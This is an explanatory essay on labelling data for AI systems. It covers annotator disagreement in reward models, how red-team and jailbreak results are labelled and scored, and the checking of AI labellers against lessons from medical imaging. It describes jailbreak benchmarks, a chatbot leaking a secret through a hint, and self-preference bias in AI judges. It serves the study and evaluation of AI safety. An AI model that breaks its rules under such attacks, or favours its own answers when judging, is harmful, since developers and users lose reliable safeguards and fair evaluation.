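A reward model trained on every vote may still not learn where people disagree. A Bradley–Terry model stores only the gap between two scores, so a small gap could mean that everyone slightly prefers A or that people have strong, opposing preferences.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts each response's average score and how much people's scores vary. Suppose A's average is 0.5 higher than B's, and a difference of 1.5 or more counts as a strong preference. If the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of people strongly prefer A and almost nobody strongly prefers B. If the standard deviation is 2, then 31% strongly prefer A and 16% strongly prefer B.

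They built reward models from Llama 3 8B, an openly available language model, and tested them on 500 pairs from each dataset. Accuracy is the share of individual votes the model predicts correctly, so even a perfect model would score below 100% when annotators disagree. The AUC measures how well the model distinguishes pairs with strong votes on both sides from pairs on which annotators agree. Guessing would score 0.5.

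| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted shares of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The ordinary models were slightly worse than guessing at finding divisive pairs, even when trained on every vote. Models that predicted the spread were better at finding them and no less accurate. But their AUC of 0.65 is still modest, and a developer who deleted every pair they flagged would lose many good ones. These results, presented at a conference in 2025, support using these models to choose pairs for people to review.

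Another approach is to model each annotator. A shared network processes the response, and a separate output predicts each annotator's label. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier work in which this improved results on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech. The developer can decide afterwards whose predictions to combine, as in jury learning. Ivey and colleagues warn that methods like this may also learn annotators' mistakes as though they were opinions.

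### Telling error from a difference in values

Before choosing a model of disagreement, a developer should find out what kind of disagreement its data contains. To help identify it, the developer can give annotators more facts or clearer instructions, ask them the same questions again later, and compare groups of annotators.

| More facts or clearer instructions | Second reading | Groups | Likely explanation | What to do |
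|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the split disappears | – | – | Error or confusion | Correct the labels |
| The split remains | Many people switch sides | No pattern | Weak preference or none | Treat as close to a tie |
| The split remains | People keep their views | Groups differ | Different values or experiences | Record the split within each group |
| The split remains | People keep their views | No pattern | Personal taste | Record the overall split |

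Adding facts should come first, because a community can share a misconception as easily as a value. If pharmacists and the public disagree about a dose, the disagreement follows group membership, but showing both groups the published guidance should end it. The added facts have to be neutral, and the instructions must not define "offensive" for the annotators. Otherwise, the disagreement may disappear even though no one has corrected a mistake.

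For the second check, asking new people can't replace asking the same people again. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research that found that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as more ratings were collected, and concluded that noise alone could not explain it. Persistence by itself would not rule out noise. If everyone prefers A but misclicks 20% of the time, the votes will still split about 80 to 20 after a thousand people have answered.

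Repeat readings give a way to measure the difference. Let p be one person's chance of choosing A on any occasion. Then

agreement with oneself − agreement between people = 2 × variance of p between people

If people agree with themselves 90% of the time and with one another 66% of the time, the variance is 0.12, so one person's chance of choosing A typically differs from the average by about 35 percentage points (the square root of 0.12). If self-agreement were 68%, as it was among the ChatGPT users who judged pairs again after three days, the typical difference would be only 10 points, and most of the disagreement would come from individuals changing their own answers. Memory inflates self-agreement, so these estimates of the difference between people are upper limits.

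If two groups did not really differ, testing each of 350 conversations for a difference at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 17 false findings. To account for this, the developer can shuffle the group labels at random many times and check whether the real groups differ more than the shuffled ones.

A vote can reflect a real preference even without a group pattern, because people of the same age and background can want answers of different lengths. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest correlation with related attitudes as another sign of a real preference. For example, someone who rejects a long answer about kettles for its length should tend to reject long answers about other household jobs.

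Experiments support parts of this test, but nobody appears to have validated the whole procedure on preference data. A trial in which 20 annotators each judged 200 disputed pairs three times would take only 12,000 judgments, or 6% of the number needed to give 200,000 pairs a single label.

### A chatbot still has to give one answer

A chatbot can send only one reply to a prompt, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm needs a single reward for that reply. A reader might reasonably ask why the developer should pay to record disagreement among annotators instead of taking the majority's answer at the start.

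Doctors face the same need to act, but they can act without pretending to be certain. A dermatologist who thinks a spot is probably a haemangioma, with a 30% chance of melanoma, should still order a biopsy. A label of just "haemangioma" would leave out the melanoma risk that justifies the biopsy.

The size of a disagreement can matter in the same way for a chatbot. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer a joke to a plain answer, and the other 30% find the joke seriously offensive. If we count a gain of 1 for each person in the first group and a loss of 5 for each person in the second, the joke's average effect is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the plain answer is better even though most people prefer the joke. Majority rule also implicitly weights preferences, by counting mild and strong ones equally.

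A developer may still follow the majority, since a vote can settle a dispute without showing which answer is correct. Coyne makes the same point about authoritative choices. The developer can keep a record of how the vote split in case it later wants to use a different rule.

The rule also has to allow for error. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing a request if any user thinks the model should refuse. If 104 raters each objected by mistake 2% of the time, that policy would block 88% of harmless requests.

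Many disputes don't need one policy for everyone. A chatbot can give short answers to people who ask for them, and it can ask what the user meant when a prompt is unclear. Current tests may penalise chatbots for adapting in these ways. Zhang and colleagues used a trained reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. In six cases, one model responded to an unclear prompt by asking for clarification, and that response lost in five of them. In all 21 cases where some models complied and others refused, the judge preferred compliance.

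Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. Scoring them separately against the developer's written policy would be better, because removing them would hide how the chatbot behaves on the prompts people disagree about most.

It is unclear whether predicting disagreement produces a better chatbot. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models but left using them to train language models to future work. If the training algorithm uses only the average score, the predicted spread of scores will not directly affect the chatbot. The spread can still help a developer find prompts that need a written policy or a clarifying question.

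## Labelling the results of red teaming

Disagreement about harm matters in red teaming because developers use red-team labels to train reward models, compare systems and judge whether a product is safe to release. Many of these labels are a single "yes" or "no", even though the labeller must answer several questions at once.

### Four questions in one label

Suppose a museum runs a treasure hunt for children. Its chatbot has a written rule not to reveal where the prize is, and a tester asks anyway. The chatbot answers, "I can't tell you where it is, but the ducks have a lovely view of it." Two annotators might judge the answer like this:

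| Question | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the response break the written rule? | Yes, a hint reveals the location | No, it never named the place |
| Would it help someone cheat? | Yes | Yes |
| How severe is the harm? | Serious, because it spoils the day for 200 children | Minor, because the museum can move the prize |
| How likely is this in ordinary use? | Very, because children will ask | Very, because children will ask |

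They agree that the hint would help someone cheat, but they disagree about what "reveal" covers and how much a spoiled treasure hunt matters. If the museum had asked only whether the attack succeeded, one might have said yes and the other no, and nobody would have learned that a clearer rule could settle part of the dispute.

Now suppose the chatbot answers, "Of course! The prize is exactly where the organisers hid it." It agrees to help but tells a cheat nothing useful. If the label is meant to record useful help, calling this answer a successful attack is a false positive. *JailMeter* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the response delivers a complete answer. That test would correctly exclude the empty reply, but it might also exclude the hint about the ducks, which is incomplete but useful.

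MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks, now bases the label on two scores. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a score from 0 to 2 for legitimization (how far the response treats harmful behaviour as acceptable) and another for enablement (how much practical help it gives). For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either score makes the response a violation. The empty reply about the prize could therefore be a violation, because it goes along with the request as if it were routine. Labelling it a violation would be a false positive only if the label measured enablement alone.

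Nine reviewers tried this scheme on 40 responses. Their agreement was 0.88 on the final verdict but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. Reviewers can reach the same verdict for different reasons, since a response that scores 2 on either measure and 0 on the other is a violation. A developer who wants to know what to fix needs the separate scores. A single reviewer labelled the remaining 819 responses, so agreement on those is unknown.

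### From undefined harm to written rules

Earlier projects gave annotators less guidance. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers and let them decide what "harmful" meant. At each turn, the crowdworker saw two responses, which could both be harmless, and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these preference pairs to train a reward model. At the end, the crowdworker rated the success of their own attack from 0 to 4.

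Three reviewers then read each of 1,000 transcripts. Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.32 among the reviewers and the original attacker on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. Much of the disagreement was therefore about degree, and attackers seem to have judged their own attacks differently from the reviewers.

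The researchers also tried asking crowdworkers how harmful and how actionable the responses were, but saw no clear signal and did not report the results. Asking more questions therefore does not necessarily produce better labels. The result is weak evidence against splitting the label, though, because the crowdworkers had no definition of harm and may not have known enough to tell whether instructions would work.

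*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a study at Google DeepMind, gave annotators more structure. 225 people produced 8,360 conversations, each aimed at breaking one rule in a content policy. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken the rule, and gave written reasons. If their ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read both sets of reasons, gave a third rating and explained it. The researchers kept all the ratings.

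This threshold misses some important disputes. If one annotator thinks the rule was probably broken and another thinks it probably wasn't, their ratings are only one step apart, so the case never goes to the arbitrator. Overall agreement was also modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa) of 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 for a yes-or-no answer. These values are close to Ganguli and colleagues' result, but the conversations and statistics differ too much for a fair comparison.

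The written reasons were more informative than the ratings. Annotators disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rules. When a trick had produced the harmful response, some blamed the attacker rather than the model. These are questions about what the policy means, which the people who wrote it can answer.

*AILuminate* (2025), which describes MLCommons' general safety benchmark, includes answers to several such questions. For example, a character in a story may encourage a bank robbery even though the chatbot may not. Annotators should judge the response, using the prompt only as context, and should allow information that is common knowledge unless the user shows malicious intent. Three raters labelled each sampled response, and the majority decided its label. MLCommons used these labels to train automatic evaluators.

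Clear rules can still produce the wrong label. For medical advice, annotators check only whether the response includes a suitable disclaimer, even if the advice looks false. A chatbot that recommended a toxic dose of paracetamol, 8 grams a day, and added "ask your doctor" would satisfy that rule, and annotators could agree perfectly that it did.

*STAR* also tested whether it matters who judges. When an attack targeted a demographic group, members of that group usually labelled the result, but the researchers collected some labels from outsiders for comparison. Group members found a broken rule in 50% of the hate-speech conversations and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be chance. (The combined figure for outsiders is unreliable, because Weidinger and colleagues give it as 30% in one place and 39% in another.)

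A higher rate doesn't prove that group members are more accurate. The argument for matching is that they are more likely to recognise an indirect insult and have a stronger claim to decide what insults them.

If contestants in a public exercise choose which transcripts to submit to a panel of judges for points, the share that the panel accepts is a poor measure of how often attacks succeed. Contestants will also concentrate on whatever wins points. Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with data from an exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention. The DEF CON conversations clustered around topics such as passwords and personal data, although the organisers had not described these as key targets. Even if a panel judged every such transcript correctly, most kinds of harm could remain untested.

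### Changing the judge changes the result

Many red-teaming researchers still don't define the harm they are counting. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to an automatic evaluator.

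Wan and colleagues applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two models. One of the researchers also labelled every response and found attack success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference too small to show that either model was safer. The evaluators' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator made the second model look significantly worse, largely because it counted 32 refusals as successful attacks, most of them replies to questions about bombs or other weapons.

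The evaluators were unanimous on 89% of the responses, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that the researcher counted as successes. As with the invented transcripts at the start, the high overall agreement came mostly from easy, harmless cases.

Under the researcher's own rule, a fake-news response counted as a success only if it could plausibly cause harm, but a response that gave steps for weapons or hacking counted even if the steps would not work. The looser standard makes sense when the annotator can't tell whether the steps would work, but it counts useless instructions that an expert might have ruled out.

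Annotators can agree well on technical harms. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two people independently labelled a fifth of the sample and agreed with a kappa of 0.80. Across 600 labelled examples, the automatic evaluators wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. They missed 11% of successful attacks in cybersecurity and 33% in biology, so if both fields had the same reported success rate, more successful attacks would go uncounted in biology.

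The researchers had people re-examine every example on which the evaluators and the human label differed, without seeing the earlier labels. Reviewing only disputed cases can correct mistakes on either side, but not mistakes that both sides made.

False positives inflate the measured attack success rate most when real successes are rare. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), the best evaluator wrongly flagged 5.8% of harmless responses on one test set. If 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful and an evaluator with that error rate catches them all, it will also flag about 574 harmless ones. The developer will then report a success rate of 6.7% when the true rate is 1%.

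Using one evaluator for every model does not make a comparison fair either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two models and the evaluator is right 80% of the time on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the evaluator misses more harmful responses from the first model and flags more harmless ones from the second. Developers therefore need human labels for each model they compare.

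### Choosing cases because the model failed

Imaging companies also test their products on difficult cases. The FDA encourages this, which it calls stress testing, and gives the example of adding small polyps to a test of a program that detects colon polyps of many sizes. It warns that the results may be biased. For instance, if the program helps doctors most with small polyps, a test with many of them will exaggerate its benefit in ordinary practice.

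The FDA advises against choosing test cases according to how the device performed on them. Suppose a program finds 90 of 100 small polyps. It would score zero on a test built from the ten it missed and 100% on a test built from the other 90, and neither score would show how well it detects small polyps.

Red teamers choose cases by this criterion. They try different approaches, drop those that fail and develop those that work. This is a good way to find faults, and an imaging company should study its ten missed polyps for the same reason, but it is a poor way to estimate how common faults are.

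Maple and colleagues used model failures to select both their prompts and their attack settings. They ran about 12,000 prompts through 12 models and kept only the prompts that drew an unsafe response from at least two. Among these, they favoured prompts that most models had handled safely, and reviewers picked 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. For each attack, they chose the settings that worked best on three models.

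The researchers chose only prompts that had failed at least 2 times in 12 (17%) during screening. When they later gave the same prompts unaltered to the eight models in the benchmark, only 11% of the responses were unsafe. For violent crime, only 1.6% were (three of 192). Screening used a different group of models, which may explain much of the drop. But some of the original failures were probably due to chance or evaluator error and would not reliably recur, so a developer who fixed nothing could see the same kind of improvement on a second test.

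The benchmark has some protection against this. Its rules exclude from testing any model that helped build the attacks, although the researchers found one exception too late and disclosed it. The benchmark also compares plain and attacked versions of the same requests, so it can still show whether attacks weaken a model's safeguards on these prompts.

A difficult case must also belong in the test. The FDA wants challenging images to come from patients for whom the device is intended. In red teaming, the equivalent is a request the model could not fulfil without breaking a rule. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier project had labelled as forbidden political activity. They judged that one clearly asked for something the company's policy forbade, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Answering those two helpfully would have made a model look less safe.

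### An attack success rate is not a failure rate in use

Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts and 300 succeed, for an attack success rate of 30%. The chatbot has a million conversations a day, and the developer somehow knows how often each kind goes wrong:

| Kind of conversation | Number per day | Share that go wrong | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 998,900 | 0.01% | 100 |
| Plain request for something harmful | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
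| Deliberate attack | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 150 |

With these invented figures, the failure rate in use is 0.015%, 2,000 times lower than the 30% attack success rate. Two-thirds of the failures happen in ordinary conversations, which the red team never tested. The attack success rate also doesn't predict how the total will change. If someone publishes a working attack and 10,000 people try it the next day, attacks will cause about 3,000 failures at the same success rate.

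A success rate also means little unless researchers report how many attempts they allowed per request. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. They chose 392 because, in one published comparison, the researchers had allowed their own method that many responses per request and a rival method only one.

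Imaging companies face a similar problem when they add extra cancer cases to a test. If a program flags 90% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it, and half the women in the test have cancer, then 90% of those it flags will have the disease. In a screening programme where 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, the figure falls to about 7%. Companies can correct for the extra cases because screening programmes record how common cancer is. A chatbot developer would have to estimate how often people attack its product, and attackers change their behaviour when they learn what works.

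A chatbot with a low failure rate can still be unsafe. One response that helps somebody build a weapon could outweigh 100 ordinary failures, so the label needs a separate field for severity.

### Who should answer each question

Imaging-style truthing suits red-team labels better than most preference labels, because the rules are written down and the instructions in a response either work or don't. The right procedure still depends on the question labellers are asked.

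Domain experts should judge whether a response would help someone cause technical harm. A layperson can mistake confident nonsense for a working method, or miss the detail that makes a vague answer dangerous. *STAR* used medical professionals and fact-checkers for some rules, and MLCommons commissioned psychiatrists to look for dangerous responses about self-harm that ordinary annotators may miss. The case for experts rests mainly on argument, though, because *STAR* tested the effect of matching annotators by demographic group but not by profession.

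This need not take much expert time. At least one evaluator flagged 122 of Wan and colleagues' 1,040 responses. An expert could read those and a random sample of the rest.

Arbitration with recorded reasons works well for deciding whether a response broke a rule, because policy writers can clarify the instructions when a dispute recurs. Recorded reasons might also have explained why safety specialists and crowd raters so often disagreed about the DICES conversations. The dataset should keep every vote, as *STAR* did, and the arbitrator should also see cases where two annotators narrowly disagree about whether a rule was broken.

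Written severity scales are the least tested of these practices. Ganguli and colleagues' scale measured an attack's success, and *STAR*'s measured how sure annotators were that a rule was broken. *AILuminate* bases its grades on the percentage of violations, so a defamatory sentence counts as much as help with a nerve agent. A severity scale could describe each level by its consequences, from harm that someone could undo in a day to harm that could kill many people. Such descriptions might reduce the large swings that Ghafouri and colleagues found when people rated harm from 0 to 100. Choosing the levels requires value judgments, so experts in chemistry or computing shouldn't choose them alone.

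Annotators should not guess how likely a situation is in ordinary use. The developer can estimate that from usage records and keep the estimate separate from the label.

### Secrecy and distress

Outsiders often can't check red-team labels. MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and the details of its evaluators, partly to stop developers from tuning models to the test. Only authorised reviewers can see the evidence. Ganguli and colleagues published their attacks but acknowledged that others could use them to train more harmful models. They also observed that companies have strong reasons to keep embarrassing results private.

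Secrecy is hardest to avoid when labelling the results for which experts are most useful. An expert who explains why a set of instructions would fail may also reveal how to correct them. In such cases, a developer could publish the scores and how far the experts agreed, and let a few trusted outsiders read the experts' reasons.

The work can also harm the people who do it. Ganguli and colleagues gave reviewers warnings, a preview of each transcript, the option to skip it, and a group chat where they could talk to one another and the researchers. Reviewers generally reported few negative emotions in a survey, but it was optional and went out after ten tasks, so it may have missed people who disliked the work and left.

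Reviewers should be allowed to skip transcripts, but this can bias the results. If they skip the worst ones, the labelled sample will look milder than the full set, which is a form of verification bias. The developer should record which transcripts reviewers skip and offer those to other reviewers who are willing to read them.

Some practices that improve labels also increase people's exposure to harmful content. Arbitration requires a third person to read the case, and demographic matching means that members of a group read the abuse aimed at them. *STAR* gave participants time to rest and the option to withdraw, and paid them for their time so that they had no reason to rush. A developer can also limit exposure by sending only disputed or high-severity cases, plus a small random sample of the rest, for further review.

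## Labels made or selected by AI models

Developers can spare people much of this work by having software label the data. Imaging researchers tried this on a large scale years before language models were good enough to evaluate one another's outputs. Radiologists who later checked the labels found many errors, including some that the original tests of the software could not have revealed.

### X-ray labels taken from reports

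A radiologist normally writes a report on every chest X-ray, so a hospital's archive contains an opinion on each image. In 2017, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used such reports to label ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images. Their software searched them for keywords such as "pneumonia" and tried to recognise negations such as "no pneumonia". A similar program labelled CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 images from Stanford, and MIMIC-CXR, a larger one from Boston.

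In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) reviewed 50 images for each ChestX-ray14 label against two standards. The permissive standard accepted any finding the image could plausibly show, and the stricter one was closer to clinical practice. The NIH team had tested its software against reports from another collection.

| Label | Correct according to reports | Correct on the image, permissive | Correct on the image, strict |
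|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | – | 14% | 10% |

The emphysema labels were so poor because the word has two meanings. In 86% of the images, the report referred to air trapped under the skin, not to the lung disease.

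The pneumothorax labels look much better, but 80% of the correctly labelled images showed a chest drain, often in a patient whose lung had already re-expanded. Among images without a drain, only 60% of the labels were correct. A program trained on these labels could learn to recognise the drain and miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Testing the program on other images from the collection might not expose the problem, because the same software labelled those too.

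In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) asked two radiologists to accept or reject the labels on 120 images from each of the other two collections. The radiologists accepted 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels, and 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 CheXpert images, and the written report supported the rejection in 64 of those cases. The software had often missed a negation or misread the context.

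Rafferty and Rajan chose 20 images for each of six labels, including some of the least reliable labels, so their percentages don't apply to the collections as a whole. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* (2020), a radiologist scored 200 CheXpert images twice and accepted 81% of the labels the first time and 77% the second. For ChestX-ray14, the figures were 67.5% and 65%.

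### A faithful copy of the wrong source

Today's language models should make far fewer mistakes with negation than this software did, but even a model that read every report correctly couldn't recover what the radiologist left out.

*VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of human labels for 500 chest X-ray studies. Five radiologists had labelled the images by majority vote, and one radiologist had labelled the summaries of the written reports. The average kappa between the two sets ranged from 0.31 to 0.43, depending on how the researchers treated uncertain labels.

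In 101 cases, the image labels recorded an enlarged heart but the report labels did not. Radiologists in intensive care often don't mention an enlarged heart unless it has changed in an important way. In 65 cases, only the report labels recorded fluid around the lung. Some of those reports described the fluid as "decreased" since an earlier scan that the image labellers had not seen.

In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists labeled 650 images and, separately, the matching reports. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. On four common findings, the kappas between the two radiologists were 0.80 to 0.94 for reports but only 0.15 to 0.67 for images. For consolidation, in which material such as pus or fluid fills the lung's air spaces, they agreed almost perfectly about the reports (0.94),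 but the report labels barely matched the final image labels (about 0.22).

The choice between report and image labels can change which program looks best, though a developer who saw only the 0.94 would think these labels were excellent. The two sets of labels ranked programs almost identically for pleural effusion, with a correlation of 0.96, but for atelectasis the correlation was only about 0.21 within a group that included several of the strongest programs.

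The image labels may also be wrong. Radiologists often need the patient's history to tell consolidation from other kinds of cloudiness in the lung, and the people labelling the images did not have it.

An AI labeller, like the radiologists who labelled reports, can be very consistent because it judges a description rather than the thing described. If it judges code by reading the programmer's explanation, it may give the same verdict every time and still miss a crash. The comparison with radiologists is an analogy, but it suggests checking an AI labeller against whatever its labels are supposed to describe.

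Jain and colleagues also trained a program to predict from a report what radiologists would see in the image, using the output of an image-recognition model as the training signal. Its labels matched the image labels better than the labels radiologists assigned from the reports did. Part of this advantage arose because the people labelling reports were instructed to leave a broad finding blank if a more specific one applied, while the program had no such rule.

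### Errors that two sources share

Expert time is scarce, so researchers often ask experts to check only the cases on which two sources disagree. The FDA calls this discrepant resolution and advises against it in its 2007 guidance on reporting diagnostic test results. The guidance includes an example with 220 people, each of whom takes a new test and an existing, imperfect one:

| New test | Existing test | People | People who have the disease |
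|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

Suppose an infallible expert checks only the nine disagreements and corrects eight errors in the existing test's results. The researchers then use the corrected results as the reference standard. By that standard, 46 people have the disease and the new test detected 45 of them, a sensitivity of 98%.

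In fact, 51 people have the disease and the new test found 44 of them, so its sensitivity is 86%. Both tests missed six of the 51, and nobody checked the people who tested negative on both. A healthy person whom both tests wrongly flagged also counts as a 45th case found by the new test.

Checking only the disagreements between two tests can only raise their apparent agreement, because it never turns an agreement into a disagreement. The FDA points out that even replacing the expert with a coin toss would raise it. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the disagreements alone, and says researchers must also check at least some of the agreements. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019) reports that experts typically advise against checking only disagreements because it gives biased estimates.

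*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) shows how large the bias can be. The study compared a grading program with the people who grade eye-screening photographs in Thailand's 13 health regions. Retina specialists adjudicated an image if the program and the regional grader disagreed and at least one of the two had graded the disease as moderate or worse. If the two agreed, their shared grade became the reference standard.

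By this standard, the program found 96.8% of the images with moderate or worse disease, and the regional graders found 73.4%. But the researchers had also sent the specialists a random 5% of the images on which the program and the grader agreed, and the specialists accepted 96.2% of those grades. When the researchers extrapolated this result to all the agreements, the program's sensitivity fell to 86.2% and the graders' to 61.1%.

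An error rate under 4% had such a large effect because most of the eyes were healthy. In a screening programme, a few missed cases in every hundred agreements can add up to a large share of all the disease.

The adjusted figures are rough, since each missed case in the sample represented about 20 in the full set. The specialists also tended to choose the more serious grade when an image was ambiguous, which may have made both the program and the graders look worse. The program's lead over the graders barely changed after the adjustment, from 23 to 25 points. Selective checking had distorted the estimates of each one's accuracy much more than the comparison between them.

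### Checking a sample of the agreements

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out how to correct for this without checking everything. Researchers divide the cases into the four combinations of results, have an expert check a random sample from each, and scale up what the expert finds. In their invented example, the expert checks 200 specimens from each group:

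| New test | Existing test | Specimens | Diseased share of sample | Estimated diseased specimens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The estimated sensitivity of the new test is (1,710 + 240)/2,040, or 95.6%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. This takes 800 expert checks. Without the existing test to sort the specimens, the same precision would take about 1,450. The method assumes that the expert is always right, so for scans it works best when a biopsy or later examination can settle the case.

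Language-model developers face the same problem when they use a reward model to decide which preference pairs to recheck. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, for example, Liu and colleagues kept pairs without relabelling them if their reward model was confident enough in the existing label.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs with known right answers, and 2,000 of the labels are wrong. The reward model agrees with 8,000 labels, including 1,000 that are wrong because the reward model and the annotators both favour long answers. It disagrees with the other 2,000, of which 1,000 are wrong. Experts then check every label it disagrees with and correct the wrong ones.

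The developer might think the dataset is clean, but 10% of the labels are still wrong, and all the remaining errors are in the same direction. The reward model will score 90% if the developer tests it on the corrected labels, even though it is right on only 80% of the pairs.

If experts also check a random 400 of the 8,000 agreements, they should find about 50 errors. The developer could then estimate that 9% to 16% of the agreed labels are wrong. The pattern in those 50 errors is more useful than the corrections, because the developer can use it to search the other 7,600 pairs for long answers that won undeservedly. The sample must include pairs on which the reward model is very confident, since a strong bias can make the model confident when it is wrong.

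On matters of taste, filtering by agreement also hides differences in preference. If 70% of people prefer response A, the reward model picks A too, and the developer keeps only the votes that match the model's choice, the data will show that everyone prefers A.

Nobody seems to have repeated the Thai analysis on a preference dataset. The case for sampling agreements in preference data is based on arithmetic and the imaging result, but trying it would take little work.

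### How AI labellers judge responses

The simplest AI labeller reads a prompt and two responses, shown in random order, and chooses the better one. For each new pair, Liu and colleagues' system also retrieved similar pairs that people had already labelled and added them to the instructions as examples. Several language models then judged the pair, each more than once, and the system combined their answers. Repeating the question reduces the random variation in one model's answers, and using different models can offset a bias that only one of them has. The models can still copy mistakes from the human-labelled examples.

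Instead of examples, a developer can supply written principles, such as "choose the response that is less likely to help someone commit a crime". This makes the developer's policy explicit and easy to change. The labeller still has to decide how each principle applies and may have to weigh conflicting principles.

A rubric breaks the judgment into smaller decisions, which a physician can check in much more detail than an overall preference. For a question about sudden chest pain, it might give six points for telling the user to call an ambulance, two for telling them not to drive and two for using plain language. If the labeller wrongly gives six points to an answer that says "see your doctor this week", a physician can find the mistake by checking one decision.

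An answer can score well on every criterion in a rubric and still contain a dangerous statement that the rubric's author did not anticipate. A developer therefore needs to test the rubric as well as the model that applies it. One way is to ask physicians to rank some answers without seeing the rubric, then look for cases where the rubric scores give a different order.

### Qualifying an AI labeller

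Human readers have to show that they can do the task, and it makes sense to require the same of a model. The choice of test matters too. By the NIH team's measure, the X-ray software labelled enlarged hearts perfectly, but that test compared its labels with reports and did not measure how often the labels matched the images.

Agreement with individual experts is also weak evidence that a model is qualified to label. Suppose two physicians apply a rubric and agree on 68% of the decisions, while a model agrees with each physician on 75%. These figures don't establish that the model is more accurate than the physicians. If each physician errs independently on 20% of decisions, the model could be wrong on only 8%, with mistakes unrelated to theirs, or it could also be wrong on 20% but share three-eighths of each physician's mistakes.

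Adjudicated cases can distinguish these possibilities if the adjudicators had information or training that the physicians lacked. The developer should report the model's accuracy separately for each kind of question, since a model that checks code well may be poor at judging sympathy. For matters of taste, the test should compare the split of votes the model predicts with the actual votes of a representative sample.

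Innolitics, the consultancy that builds AI judges, proposed a version of this to the FDA in 2024. Engineers and radiologists would audit the AI grader's decisions and require an acceptance rate above 95%, while a second model checked the first. The human audit is sensible, but a single pass mark could hide serious failures. If 3% of answers are dangerous and the grader approves every answer, it will be right 97% of the time. The audit needs enough dangerous answers to measure how many the grader misses.

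The consultancy also suggests that experts could label 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, and the developer could use those to prepare a model to judge the rest. This could save much of the experts' time, but the developer would have to hold back some of the 1,000 to test the model fairly.

### Independence from the system being judged

The FDA's expectation that adjudicators be independent applies to AI adjudicators too. The agency's 2007 guidance gives a statistical reason for such a rule. If a new test helps determine the reference standard, a comparison between the two will probably be biased in the test's favour. A reward model that helped select or correct an evaluation set should not be scored on that set, and a language model should not be the only judge of its own answers.

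A model may favour answers that resemble its own, a bias known as self-preference. To measure it, the developer should have experts judge the same pairs as the model, without knowing who wrote each answer. Counting how often the model chooses its own answers isn't enough, because those answers may be better. If the experts choose the model's answers 50% of the time and the model chooses them 58% of the time, self-preference may explain the eight-point difference.

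If the model's answers are also longer, a preference for length may explain some or all of its apparent self-preference. A second labeller from another company could help separate the two explanations. If it also chooses the first model's answers 58% of the time, a bias that both labellers share, such as one towards length, becomes more likely.

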